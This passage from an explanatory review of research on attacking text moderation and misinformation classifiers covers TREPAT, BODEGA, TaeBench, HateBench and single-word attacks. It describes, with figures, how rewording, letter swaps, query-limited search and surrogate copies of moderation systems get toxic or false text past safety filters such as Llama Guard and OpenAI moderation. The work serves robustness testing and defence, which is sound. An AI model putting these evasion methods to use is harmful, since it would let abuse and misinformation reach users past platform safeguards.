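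Some of this disagreement depends on the choice of labels. In 43% of the disputed test posts, no annotator chose "normal", so a platform that bans both hateful and offensive posts could ignore those disputes. Expertise and a simpler choice may also increase agreement. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.42 for HateXplain and 0.75 for a Portuguese collection in which two experts decided only whether a comment was offensive.

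Instructions can matter even more. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 tweets. The first group said whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful, the second applied detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition of hate speech.

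| Instructions | Average agreement (%) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Personal judgement | 73.9 | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7 | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5 | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa has the same scale as Cohen's but works for more than two readers. The short definition was no better than no definition.

At these rates, disagreement between labelers could distort a test of edits. Suppose one person labels an original post and another labels the edited version, both using personal judgement. They would disagree about 26% of the time even if the post hadn't been edited, which is close to the 28% of unexpected labels in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. With detailed guidelines, they would disagree about 6% of the time. Even the two researchers who checked Sen and colleagues' edits by hand had to settle some disagreements by discussion.

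The share of attempts that count as real errors also depends on how researchers resolve disagreements between readers. Suppose that 80 of 100 attempts to reword hateful posts flip the verdict. Readers agree that 50 of these 80 texts are still hateful and 10 are now harmless, but they disagree about the other 20. The share of real errors is 50% if the disputed texts count as harmless and 70% if they count as hateful. If the researchers discard the disputed texts, it is 50 of the remaining 80 attempts, or 62.5%. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that use a simple majority vote, 27 that bring in additional annotators and nine that discard disputed texts.

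### Should contested texts be test items?

The case against counting close votes is that they don't clearly show an error. If five readers split three to two, replacing one reader could reverse the "true" label, so a classifier that agrees with the two has not clearly failed. For a platform that wants to enforce one policy, Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. By that reasoning, the platform should decide how its rule applies to such posts before testing whether the classifier follows it. HateCheck likewise left out cases with a three-to-two split.

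The argument for including texts that people disagree about is that a test without them is too easy. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected five judgements on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. All five judgements matched for about 43% of the tweets. The researchers had deliberately chosen many difficult tweets, and they estimate full agreement on about 69% of an ordinary sample. BERT's F1 score was 0.86 on tweets with full agreement, 0.77 when one person dissented and 0.57 when the vote was three to two.

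OffensEval, a popular public test, contained few contested tweets. Leonardelli and colleagues had a sample of them relabelled, and at least four of five people agreed on 90% of the sample. The competing systems averaged 0.92 on tweets with full agreement and 0.66 on the most contested ones, so their overall scores were high in large part because most of the tweets were easy.

The labels of contested tweets are not random either. When Leonardelli and colleagues trained BERT on contested tweets alone, its F1 score was 0.64, and it fell to 0.51 when they replaced the labels with coin tosses. Discarding such texts therefore loses information, possibly including the views of a minority who recognise an insult that others miss. But low scores on these texts don't show how much of the problem lies with the classifier, because no classifier can match every annotator when the annotators disagree.

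I think the arguments concern different uses of a test item, and much of the conflict goes away once the two uses are separate.

A tester can call a classifier unstable without a label that readers agree on, but needs one to say that the classifier let hate speech through. If readers split three to two over a post, and split the same way after someone replaces a word with a synonym, the classifier should give both versions the same verdict, whichever it is.

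Testers can then report error rates on texts whose label readers agree on, and stability on contested ones. This requires several readers to label both versions of each contested text, and it helps to let them mark more than one label as reasonable. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), forcing raters to pick a single option captures less information when the task allows several. A reader forced to choose between "hateful" and "harmless" may pick one for the original and the other for the edited version, even if both seem equally borderline.

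## Rewording misinformation under a query limit

A person can reword a blocked post and try again, but a platform is unlikely to allow thousands of attempts. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2025) tests misinformation classifiers against an attacker limited to 50 queries per text, where each version shown to the classifier counts as one query. In its method, TREPAT, a language model rewords the text, and a search then applies only as much of the rewording as it needs to flip the verdict. Unlike iFlip, TREPAT is meant to preserve the true label, so that each flip exposes a classifier error.

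### Four kinds of misinformation

The texts come from BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, built it from four existing collections and set aside about 400 texts from each for attacks.

| Task | Text | Average length in words | A text counts as not credible if |
|---|---|---:|---|
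| Propaganda | A sentence from a news article | 24 | Annotators marked a propaganda technique in it |
| Fact-checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | 41 | The evidence refutes the claim |
| Rumours | A Twitter thread | 320 | The first post spreads a rumour |
| Hyperpartisan news | A news article | 709 | Journalists rated its website as hyperpartisan |

The idea of a true label fits some of these tasks better than others. In fact-checking, a careful reader can determine the label by comparing the claim with the evidence. A news article's label describes the website it came from, so a reader can't confirm it from the article alone, and strictly speaking no edit to the article can change it.

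### Splitting a rewording into separate changes

TREPAT first divides the text into sentences or phrases, because language models, especially small ones, often leave out content when they reword long passages. A language model then rewords each piece in several ways. Przybyła and colleagues illustrate the next step with a harmless sentence, "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." A small model, Gemma 2B, turned it into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." A program compares the two versions word by word and finds three separate changes:

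- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
- "discontent" becomes "unease"

The whole rewording has an edit distance of six words, but the classifier may be sensitive to only one or two of the changes. Suppose it gives the original sentence a score of 0.70 for being not credible, with a threshold of 0.50. The first change alone lowers the score to 0.58, the second to 0.69 and the third to 0.64. The search combines the first and third, which lowers the score to 0.48 and flips the verdict. The result keeps "is resulting in", so it differs from the original by three words instead of six.

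Ten changes can be combined in 1,023 ways, far too many to test with 50 queries. TREPAT therefore uses beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising versions at each step and adds more changes only to those. If it runs out of changes, the language model rewords the best version so far.

Splitting can also damage a text, since changes in the same rewording may depend on each other. If the language model moves a phrase from the start of a sentence to the end, the program treats this as one deletion and one insertion, and applying only the deletion would lose the phrase. TREPAT discards pure deletions and insertions for this reason, but it still damages some texts. In one claim about *Hannah and Her Sisters*, it changed "an american 1986 film" to "an american 1986 american movie". Przybyła and colleagues blame the language model's tendency to hallucinate, but the splitting may be responsible.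 If the model had written "a 1986 american movie", the program would have kept the new "american" and discarded the deletion of the old one.

### How BODEGA scores an edit

BODEGA gives each edited text a score between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = flip × semantic similarity × character similarity

The first factor is 1 if the verdict flipped and 0 if it did not. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to score how close two sentences are in meaning. Character similarity depends on the Levenshtein distance, which is edit distance counted in characters instead of words:

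character similarity = 1 − Levenshtein distance / length of the longer text

Replacing "rise of" with "surge in" in the food price sentence takes six such steps, and the longer version has 70 characters, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/70, or about 0.91. If the verdict flips and BLEURT gives 0.90, the score is 1 × 0.90 × 0.91, or about 0.82. If the verdict stays the same, the score is 0. An attack's overall score is the average over all texts, so an attack that flips four verdicts out of ten with edits of this quality gets about 0.33.

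The average therefore combines how often an attack works with how little it changes the text. The character factor also favours swaps of single words over good paraphrases, which can keep the meaning while changing most of the letters. An edit can score well on this factor and still make a true claim false. BERT-ATTACK, an older method, changed the year in the claim about *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986, the year given in the evidence, to 1987. That replaced one of the claim's 47 characters, for a similarity of 0.98. The classifier was right to change its verdict, but BODEGA counted the flip as a successful attack.

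### Why 50 queries change the ranking

BERT-ATTACK had the best overall results among the eight methods in the original BODEGA tests. It first finds the words that matter most by hiding each word in turn and measuring how the classifier's score changes. It then tries replacing those words with others that BERT predicts are likely in the same place. The first step takes about one query per word, so on a long article it uses up 50 queries before any word is replaced.

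The results below without a query limit come from a competition that used BODEGA. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition. BERT-ATTACK targeted classifiers based on BERT both with and without the limit.

| Task | Verdicts flipped without a limit (%) | Average queries without a limit | Verdicts flipped with 50 queries (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
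| Propaganda | 70 | 80 | 35 |
| Fact-checking | 77 | 147 | 31 |
| Rumours | 44 | 774 | 5 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 96 | 648 | 0 |

News articles were the easiest texts to attack when there was no query limit, but the hardest when there was one. A long article offers many words to replace, which helps an attacker who can try them all, but an attacker with 50 attempts can test only a small fraction.

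Platforms don't publish how many posts they accept from one user, so Przybyła and colleagues chose a limit of 50 queries based on outside estimates of 10 to 100 posts a day. TREPAT was clearly ahead of the older methods with limits of 10, 50 and 100 queries, but BeamAttack, which was designed for unlimited queries, began to show an advantage at 250. BeamAttack also uses beam search, but it replaces single words. Its competition version averaged more than 10,000 queries per text against the BERT rumour classifier.

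The best attack therefore depends on the number of queries allowed, and testing without a limit can lead to choosing a defence against the wrong attacker. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, notes that many tests assume plenty of queries or repeated feedback, and calls for tests that allow few queries. The competition's organisers suggest limiting access to a classifier as a first barrier against attacks. That can't protect a model that anyone can download, such as Llama Guard, because an attacker can query a private copy as often as they like.

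### Results against the BERT classifiers

Przybyła and colleagues compared two versions of TREPAT with three word-replacement methods. The full version splits each of the language model's rewordings into changes, while the simple version uses the rewordings as they are. They also adapted BERT-ATTACK to the query limit by choosing words at random instead of testing them all first. Each cell gives the percentage of verdicts flipped with at most 50 queries, followed by the average BODEGA score.

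| Method | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | Hyperpartisan news |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-ATTACK | 34.6 / 0.23 | 30.9 / 0.23 | 5.3 / 0.03 | 0.0 / 0.00 |
| BERT-ATTACK, random words | 34.6 / 0.23 | 16.8 / 0.12 | 6.3 / 0.03 | 11.0 / 0.07 |
| BeamAttack | 24.0 / 0.17 | 10.1 / 0.09 | 3.6 / 0.03 | 0.0 / 0.00 |
| TREPAT, simple | 56.3 / 0.16 | 64.4 / 0.38 | 17.1 / 0.10 | 30.0 / 0.26 |
| TREPAT, full | 38.7 / 0.23 | 44.4 / 0.33 | 14.2 / 0.12 | 18.5 / 0.17 |

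On fact-checking, the full version of TREPAT flipped 44% of verdicts, while the best word-replacement method flipped 31%. On long news articles, the figures were 18.5% and 11%. On short propaganda sentences, BERT-ATTACK matched TREPAT's score, because 50 queries are enough to try changes to much of a 24-word sentence.

The simple version of TREPAT, which skips the splitting, flipped more verdicts than the full version in all four tasks, but its edits were larger. On propaganda, its average character similarity was 0.46, against 0.82 for the full version, and its semantic similarity was 0.54, against 0.71. It therefore had the lowest propaganda score despite the highest flip rate. On long articles the difference in similarity nearly disappears, because even a completely reworded sentence is a small part of 709 words.

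The choice of language model mattered little, so an attacker would not need an expensive one. In preliminary tests with six open models of one to nine billion parameters, no model was best at everything, and the smallest did best on rumours and news.

The flip rates overstate the number of errors, even if every edit preserved the text's true label. They are calculated over all the texts in each set (180 of 405, or 44.4%, on fact-checking), whereas Chen and colleagues require that the classifier judged the original text correctly. The BERT propaganda classifier had an F1 score of only 0.64, so some of its flips were probably corrections. Other flips made the classifier label credible texts as misinformation, which is an error but doesn't help someone trying to spread falsehoods.

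### Larger classifiers were not reliably sturdier

The researchers repeated the test on three other types of classifier. One was a BiLSTM, a small network trained from scratch, and the other two were fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that the full version of TREPAT flipped.

| Classifier | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | Hyperpartisan news |
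|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BiLSTM | 54.6 | 57.5 | 21.5 | 20.8 |
| BERT | 38.7 | 44.4 | 14.2 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 49.3 | 33.3 | 17.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 39.2 | 34.1 | 18.3 | 12.8 |

The BiLSTM was the most vulnerable classifier on every task. The two Gemma models resisted the rewording better than BERT on fact-checking and news but worse on propaganda and rumours.

The ranking also depends on the attack. In the original BODEGA tests, which had no query limit, Przybyła and colleagues also measured how well attacks could get correctly flagged misinformation past a classifier. On fact-checking, the best attack scored 27% higher against the larger Gemma than against BERT, the reverse of what TREPAT's flip rates suggest. Yet Gemma was more accurate on unedited claims, with an F1 score of 0.97 compared with BERT's 0.94. High accuracy on unedited text is therefore weak evidence that a classifier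 will resist edits.

One of the two TREPAT versions had the highest BODEGA score in 15 of the 16 combinations of classifier and task. This count includes a tie with BERT-ATTACK on propaganda and uses the better TREPAT version for each combination. For news articles and the Gemma classifiers, only the simple version was ahead. With Gemma 2B, BERT-ATTACK with random words flipped more news verdicts than either TREPAT version (28% against 23% and 15%), but its edits had lower semantic similarity.

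These classifiers are small by current standards, but newer models also change their verdicts when only the style of a text changes. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tested 50 real entertainment articles before and after rewriting them in a more serious news style. GPT-5.2 wrongly called 11 of the originals and 16 of the rewrites fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 called five fake in each version, but it corrected three of its mistakes on the rewrites and made three new ones. The sample is small, and the study didn't search for edits that would fool the models, so these figures can't be compared with TREPAT's.

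### High scores for edits that changed the meaning

BODEGA assumes that a text keeps its true label if the edited version is similar enough to the original. The 2024 competition tested this assumption on fact-checking. Six teams made unlimited queries to attack a RoBERTa classifier that the organisers had trained to resist such edits. Pairs of annotators, one organiser and one participant, then read 100 successful edits per team and decided whether the meaning had survived. A third person settled disagreements.

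The last column multiplies the two before it, as in the correction for real errors described earlier.

| Team | BODEGA score | Verdicts flipped (%) | Flips that kept the meaning (%) | Flipped and kept the meaning (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 100 | 7 | 7 |
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 100 | 11 | 11 |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 100 | 62 | 62 |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 100 | 14 | 14 |
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 68 | 96 | 65 |
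| SINAI | 0.44 | 50 | 99 | 50 |

OpenFact and TextTrojaners had the best scores but the worst results with human readers. Both replaced words, and OpenFact's edits often changed times and places. SINAI replaced letters with similar-looking characters, which readers hardly notice. Yet the average semantic similarity, measured with BLEURT, was only slightly lower for TextTrojaners (0.84) than for SINAI (0.89).

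The TextTrojaners team created BeamAttack. In a later paper, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) report that 63% of the edits they checked changed the meaning and another 30% made no sense. As with BAE and CLARE, BeamAttack's replacement words fit the sentence but often change its meaning. The method can also delete words, which breaks the grammar.

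Fact-checking is an especially hard test because a single name or number can decide the label. Przybyła and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks when they read BERT-ATTACK's 20 highest-scoring edits in each of the four tasks. The edits greatly changed the meaning of eight rumour threads, five fact-checking texts, one news article and no propaganda sentences. When one sentence in a long article changes, the others still convey the message, but the replies in a thread often don't repeat what the first post said.

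### What the linguists compared

Because of the competition's results, Przybyła and colleagues had two linguists compare TREPAT's edits with those of the best word-replacement method for each task and classifier. The linguists saw 350 original texts, each with one edit from each method, and didn't know which method had produced which edit. For each text, they chose the edit that better preserved the meaning and the one that sounded more natural. The percentages exclude answers of "both" or "neither".

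| Task | Texts compared | TREPAT better at preserving meaning (%) | TREPAT more natural (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Propaganda | 165 | 64 | 53 |
| Fact-checking | 100 | 66 | 40 |
| Rumours | 41 | 69 | 52 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 44 | 75 | 59 |

TREPAT does consistently better on meaning, although the last two rows are based on few texts. When both linguists judged a text and both made a choice, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness. They would have agreed half the time if they had chosen at random, so the naturalness results in particular are weak evidence.

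This comparison ranks two methods but doesn't measure how many edits kept the true label. The 66% for fact-checking could mean that TREPAT kept the label in 90% of its edits and BERT-ATTACK in 70%, or that the figures were 30% and 10%. The guidelines asked the linguists to choose even when the difference was small, so they could have chosen an edit that was only slightly less wrong. TREPAT's flip rates therefore can't be corrected as the competition's can. The comparison also covers only texts on which both methods succeeded, and the texts that only TREPAT could flip may have needed larger changes.

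Two edits from the fact-checking task show why the missing figure matters. According to the evidence, the film *The Disaster Artist* premiered in March 2017, and the claim was that it was eight years old. BERT-ATTACK changed "8" to "1". The collection of claims appeared in 2018, when the film was about a year old, so this edit made a false claim roughly true, and a classifier was right to change its verdict. TREPAT awkwardly reworded the evidence instead of the claim, which stayed false.

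TREPAT does not always avoid the problem. Another example paired the claim that the American football player Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers with evidence that the team had selected him in the 2011 draft. TREPAT removed the team from the evidence and repeated that he "was selected by the 2011 nfl draft". Przybyła and colleagues present this as an example of unnatural repetition, but the edit also removed the only link between the evidence and the claim.

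Both of TREPAT's edits changed the evidence. BODEGA allows this because the evidence comes from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. But someone who posts a false claim usually has no control over the passage that a fact-checking system retrieves. A more realistic test would also report results for edits to the claim alone.

Another approach is to remove unrealistic edits before measuring their effect on the classifier. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and language models had at most ten attempts to reword a statement to fool a classifier that detects deception. Participants then rated how realistically each statement followed from a summary of the story behind it. The human rewordings received lower ratings than the original statements, so the researchers excluded the lowest-rated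 70 of 293. They excluded none of the language models' rewordings.

### What the attacker can see and what the generator will write

TREPAT needs the classifier's numerical score. In the food price example, the scores showed that "surge in" helped and "has caused" hardly did. An ordinary user learns only whether the platform accepted the post, so all three changes would have looked equally useless until a combination worked. Przybyła and colleagues chose to require the score so that a company could use the method to test its own classifier but an attacker could not apply it directly to a platform. The flip rates therefore describe a test by the classifier's owner or someone with similar access, and are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would succeed in 50 attempts.

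The comparison with BeamAttack may also be unfair. The researchers used the smallest search settings that its developers had considered, but BeamAttack still ran out of queries on nearly every long text. They expect better tuning to improve it and other older methods. An attacker who remembers which edits worked earlier could also need fewer queries than TREPAT does.

The language models also tended to replace crude or sensitive language with euphemisms. TREPAT's filter removed most of these because they changed the original too much. This probably lowered TREPAT's success rate on misinformation, which is often crude. With hate speech, such replacements could also change the true label, since a post may stop breaking the rules once a model replaces a slur with a polite word.

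## Toxic word substitutions tested on four moderation systems

Przybyła and colleagues tested TREPAT on classifiers they had trained themselves. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) tested edited texts on four moderation systems that developers could install or access online. Its collection contains more than 260,000 toxic texts in which a program replaced words or letters to get them past a classifier. A language model helped filter these texts but did not write the edits, so the results are only weak evidence of how well language models rewrite abuse. The comparison is still useful because it is large, covers real systems and includes errors in both directions.

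### How the researchers made and filtered the edits

The edits came from 25 recipes. Each combines a way of changing words, a way of searching for the words to change and, usually, a limit on how far the text can differ from the original. Some recipes replace a word with a synonym or with a word that BERT predicts, and others insert, delete or swap letters. Twenty are variants of ToxicTrap, an attack from *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024). The other five, including TextFooler and PWWS, are general methods for attacking text classifiers.

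A recipe needs a classifier to attack, so the researchers trained three as stand-ins. They trained two on Jigsaw, a collection of Wikipedia discussion comments labeled for toxicity, and one on tweets labeled "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither". Every attack started with a toxic text that the stand-in flagged, and it succeeded if the stand-in allowed the edited version. The attacks produced 936,742 texts.

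About one in nine of these edited sentences was no longer toxic, which made the edit invalid. For example, "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle and this state!" became "We have capable geeks running Seattle and this state!" In one valid edit, "Because Sword is an imbecile!" became "Because Sword is an knucklehead!", which is still an insult.

Zhu and colleagues removed duplicates, ungrammatical texts and texts that a classifier rated as unnatural. A final filter kept only texts that two models both classified as toxic. The models were Mistral 7B, a small language model prompted with five worked examples, and a version of RoBERTa that the researchers had fine-tuned on human labels. Human raters judged a random sample of 200 texts from each stage.

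| Stage | Texts left | Toxic according to raters (%) | Natural according to raters (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw edits | 936,742 | 88.5 | 79.6 |
| After removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8 | 81.6 |
| After the grammar check | 425,048 | 88.7 | 80.9 |
| After the naturalness filter | 401,782 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| After the toxicity filter | 264,672 | 94.2 | 86.0 |

Only the last filter raised the toxic share, from 88.0% to 94.2%. With 200 texts per sample, the true gain could be from about 1 to 12 percentage points.

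That filter also discarded many good test items, about 33,000 harmless texts and 104,000 toxic ones if the raters' percentages are right. Mistral or RoBERTa had failed to label those 104,000 as toxic, so they may have been the hardest texts in the collection, and the remaining ones may make an easier test. Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of toxicity. The raters' guidelines counted even a non-explicit request for sexual advice as toxic, while Mistral was prompted to check for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language.

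### Misses and false alarms

The researchers then tested whether these edits would also flip the verdicts of four other systems. Reusing the edits saves time, because running the 20 ToxicTrap recipes on the toxic comments took about 30 hours for a single stand-in.

They also ran the recipes in the opposite direction, starting with harmless texts and editing them until the stand-in flagged them. This took 406 hours for the same stand-in and gave far fewer results. The three stand-ins together yielded 102,667 raw edits, of which 4,193 passed the filters. The toxicity filter, which this time kept only texts it judged harmless, removed nine in ten of the texts that reached it. The extended collection is called TaeBench+.

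The four systems were:

- Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier from the company Unitary
- the first version of Llama Guard
- text-moderation-007, the model behind OpenAI's moderation service at the time
- NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots, here running on GPT-3.5 Turbo

The table shows their results on 38,539 toxic and 1,575 harmless edits of Jigsaw comments. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of toxic texts flagged and the share of harmless texts allowed.

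| System | Toxic texts let through (%) | Harmless texts flagged (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | 77.2 | 3.5 | 59.6 |
| Detoxify | 36.2 | 81.3 | 41.3 |
| OpenAI moderation | 21.7 | 33.4 | 72.5 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 8.9 | 60.3 | 65.4 |

As with SiftNinja on HateCheck, judging robustness requires both the miss rate and the false positive rate. Zhu and colleagues call NeMo Guardrails the best performer because it missed the fewest toxic texts, but it also flagged 60% of the harmless ones, so its low miss rate may come partly from a tendency to flag any text. Llama Guard missed more toxic texts than NeMo Guardrails but flagged fewer harmless ones.

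A filter that flagged everything or nothing would have a balanced accuracy of 50%. Detoxify scored lower, probably because it resembles the stand-ins. Like them, it was trained on comments from Jigsaw, and the recipes had selected edits that fooled such models in both directions.

The results also depend heavily on the texts. Detoxify flagged 81% of the harmless Jigsaw edits but only 3 of 126 harmless tweets.

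### What the systems missed before the edits

To measure the effect of the edits, we need to compare a system's miss rate on the edited texts with its miss rate on the originals. Zhu and colleagues report the miss rate on the originals for three of the systems. The figures are the percentages of toxic texts that each system let through.

| System | Jigsaw, unedited | Jigsaw, edited | Tweets, unedited | Tweets, edited |
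|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detoxify | 9.1 | 36.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 |
| OpenAI moderation | 24.1 | 21.7 | 24.9 | 36.4 |
| Llama Guard | 43.8 | 77.2 | 26.8 | 67.4 |

OpenAI's service missed slightly fewer edited Jigsaw comments than unedited ones, but the two columns cover different selections of texts, so this doesn't show that the edits made abuse easier to detect. The edited set contains only comments that a stand-in first flagged and that two filter models later recognised as toxic, so their originals were probably more blatant than average. A fairer comparison would follow each text from original to edit and count only originals that the system classified correctly, as Chen and colleagues require.

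Llama Guard missed 44% of the unedited Jigsaw comments, probably in large part because of its policy. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, report that its successor, Llama Guard 2, caught only about 6.5% of Jigsaw's toxic comments, since its rules cover hate and various dangers but not ordinary rudeness. Under such a policy, a guard model is correct to allow a comment that calls someone a knucklehead.

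Furniturewala and Zubiaga also ran a fairer transfer test, using edits that had fooled BERT or RoBERTa. They counted how often Llama Guard 2 was right about the original text and wrong about the edited version. The rate was 2% to 3% for Jigsaw texts. For ToxiGen, whose implicit hate speech falls under Llama Guard's rules, it was 8% to 15% overall and 31% to 42% among toxic texts. The edits came from a different attack, so these results don't correct the 77% figure, but they show how much policy and the choice of texts can affect a transfer test.

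### A test of OpenAI's newer service

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down text-moderation-007 in October 2025 and scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown in October 2026. OpenAI replaced the moderation model with omni-moderation, which is free to use. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports a 42% improvement on an internal test in 40 languages, but better language coverage does not necessarily make the model more resistant to edits.

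*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested that resistance by repeating HateBench, a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues of attacks on hate speech written by language models. The attacks queried the moderation system directly, usually more than 100 times per text, so their success rates can't be compared with those from TaeBench.

On the same 120 hateful texts, success rates against omni-moderation differed from those against the old model by about five points on average, and most were lower. Even the weakest attack, DeepWordBug, which only changes letters, got 71% of the texts past omni-moderation. The researchers checked only about ten texts per attack by hand, and found that 80% of DeepWordBug's successful edits were still as hateful as the originals. Correcting for this as before gives a real error rate of about 57%.

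Validity also affects the comparison between the two models. TextFooler's success rate rose by about two points with the new model, but the success rate of a version barred from changing words that refer to a group fell by 13 points. The researchers suggest that the unrestricted attack often worked by altering the group's name. When it did, the text may no longer have been hate speech, and omni-moderation may have been right to allow it. The newer model therefore improved most against edits that were likely to keep the true label.

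Becker and colleagues also found a mistake in the original study's thresholds. Shen and colleagues selected texts that scored above 0.055 on the old OpenAI model but counted an attack as successful if the score was below 0.37. Six of the 120 texts already scored below 0.37, so they counted as successful attacks without any edit. On a new sample with matching thresholds, success rates were about six points lower on average, and DeepWordBug's rate against omni-moderation was 67%.

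Thresholds can also cause false alarms. When Becker and colleagues chose the threshold with the best overall F1 score for each classifier, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that said gay people are awesome. The problem did not appear in the original results, and the researchers attribute it to their thresholds.

An attacker can also exploit the transfer of edits between systems by training a copy of a moderation system. The attacker can search for edits on the copy without any query limit and send only the finished text to the real system. Becker and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa to imitate three moderation systems. The copies gave the same verdicts as the originals on 92% to 95% of texts, and many edits found on the copies also worked on the originals. Training a copy requires the real system's verdicts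 on other texts, up to about 7,000 in the main experiment, but an attacker could collect them over time.

### Training on edited toxic texts

An obvious defence is adversarial training, which adds edited texts with their true labels to the classifier's training data. Zhu and colleagues tried it with DistilBERT and Jigsaw comments. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows the effect on ordinary comments.

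| Added to the training data | Toxic edits missed | Harmless edits flagged | Balanced accuracy on edits | F1 on unedited comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 56.4 | 34.3 | 81.4 |
| Unfiltered toxic edits | 16.6 | 76.3 | 53.6 | 79.2 |
| Filtered toxic edits | 14.6 | 75.1 | 55.2 | 80.4 |
| Filtered toxic and harmless edits | 12.7 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 81.9 |
| The same, with harmless edits repeated for balance | 16.3 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 82.0 |

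Training on filtered toxic edits reduced misses from 75% to 15% but raised false alarms on harmless edits from 56% to 75%. This is probably because almost all the odd word choices in the new training data were labeled toxic, so DistilBERT could have learned to treat an odd substitution as a sign of toxicity. The score on unedited comments hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

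Adding harmless edits to the training data breaks that link, just as training on matched pairs keeps a classifier from relying on words that both versions share. DistilBERT trained on the balanced data had the same 16% miss rate as when it was trained on toxic edits alone. Its false alarm rate was clearly lower, but it still flagged 53% of the harmless edits.

The elaborate filtering helped less than the balance did. With the same number of training texts, filtered edits reduced misses by only two points more than unfiltered ones. The experiment also does not show that the training protects against new kinds of attack, because the training and test edits came from the same 25 recipes.

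The pattern was similar for Detoxify. Training on filtered toxic edits cut its misses from 54% to 23% but raised its false alarms from 2% to 23%, and balancing the data brought false alarms down to 4%. These false alarm rates probably come from the 126 tweets, although the paper says they come from Jigsaw. For example, 23.02% is 29 out of 126, but no whole number out of 1,575 gives that percentage.

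### How much a single word can do

Many successful attacks change only one word. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, wanted to know how many verdicts each word in a classifier's vocabulary could flip. For a word w, they take all the texts that the classifier gets right and try w in place of each word in turn. The word's flip capability is

κ(w) = number of texts whose verdict w can flip / number of texts tried

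and the classifier's robustness is

ρ = 1 − average of κ(w) over the whole vocabulary

Counting every flip for BERT on film reviews took 115 hours on one graphics processor. The count showed that 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each flip at least 12% of the verdicts, and the most powerful words could flip about half. For hate speech, Xu and colleagues used a faster method that may miss some flips. They estimated BERT's robustness on unseen texts at 71.4%, which means the average word could flip at least 28.6% of the verdicts.

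But κ also includes correct flips. Replacing the only slur in a post with almost any other word may well make the post harmless, and then the verdict should change. High κ values for hate speech therefore partly reflect how often one word decides the true label.

Xu and colleagues' attack is more selective. It tries the 50 words with the highest κ in different positions, rejects texts that differ too much from the original, and favors fluent ones. It succeeded on 92% of hate speech test texts against BERT and 94% against DistilBERT. Human raters found that its edits kept the true label for 87% of news stories and 93% of film reviews, but they didn't rate any hate speech. Finding the 50 words requires access to the classifier's internals, but Xu and colleagues point out that an insider could leak the list for anyone to use.

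Retraining BERT on single-word replacements raised its robustness on unseen hate speech texts from 71.4% to 92.5%, meaning the average word could flip about 8% of verdicts instead of 29%. Its accuracy on unedited texts fell by less than a percentage point. The attack still succeeded 64% of the time because the attacker needs only one of the 50 words to work.

### Looking for the weak components

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried to locate the parts of a classifier that make such attacks possible. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw and, separately, on ToxiGen. Each model has 144 attention heads, components that let it use information from other words when processing a word.

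The search had three steps:

1. They attacked each classifier with word replacements, using its internal calculations to find the changes that raised its error most. For example, BERT or RoBERTa flagged "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" but allowed it with "terms" in place of "observations". In the other direction, changing "USA" to "us" turned a harmless complaint about the immigration system into a false alarm.
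2. They set the output of one attention head to zero, ran the edited texts through the classifier again and measured its error. They repeated this for every head.
3. If the error fell without a head, they called that head vulnerable. They also ran the procedure on unedited texts, where a rise in error meant that the head was crucial.

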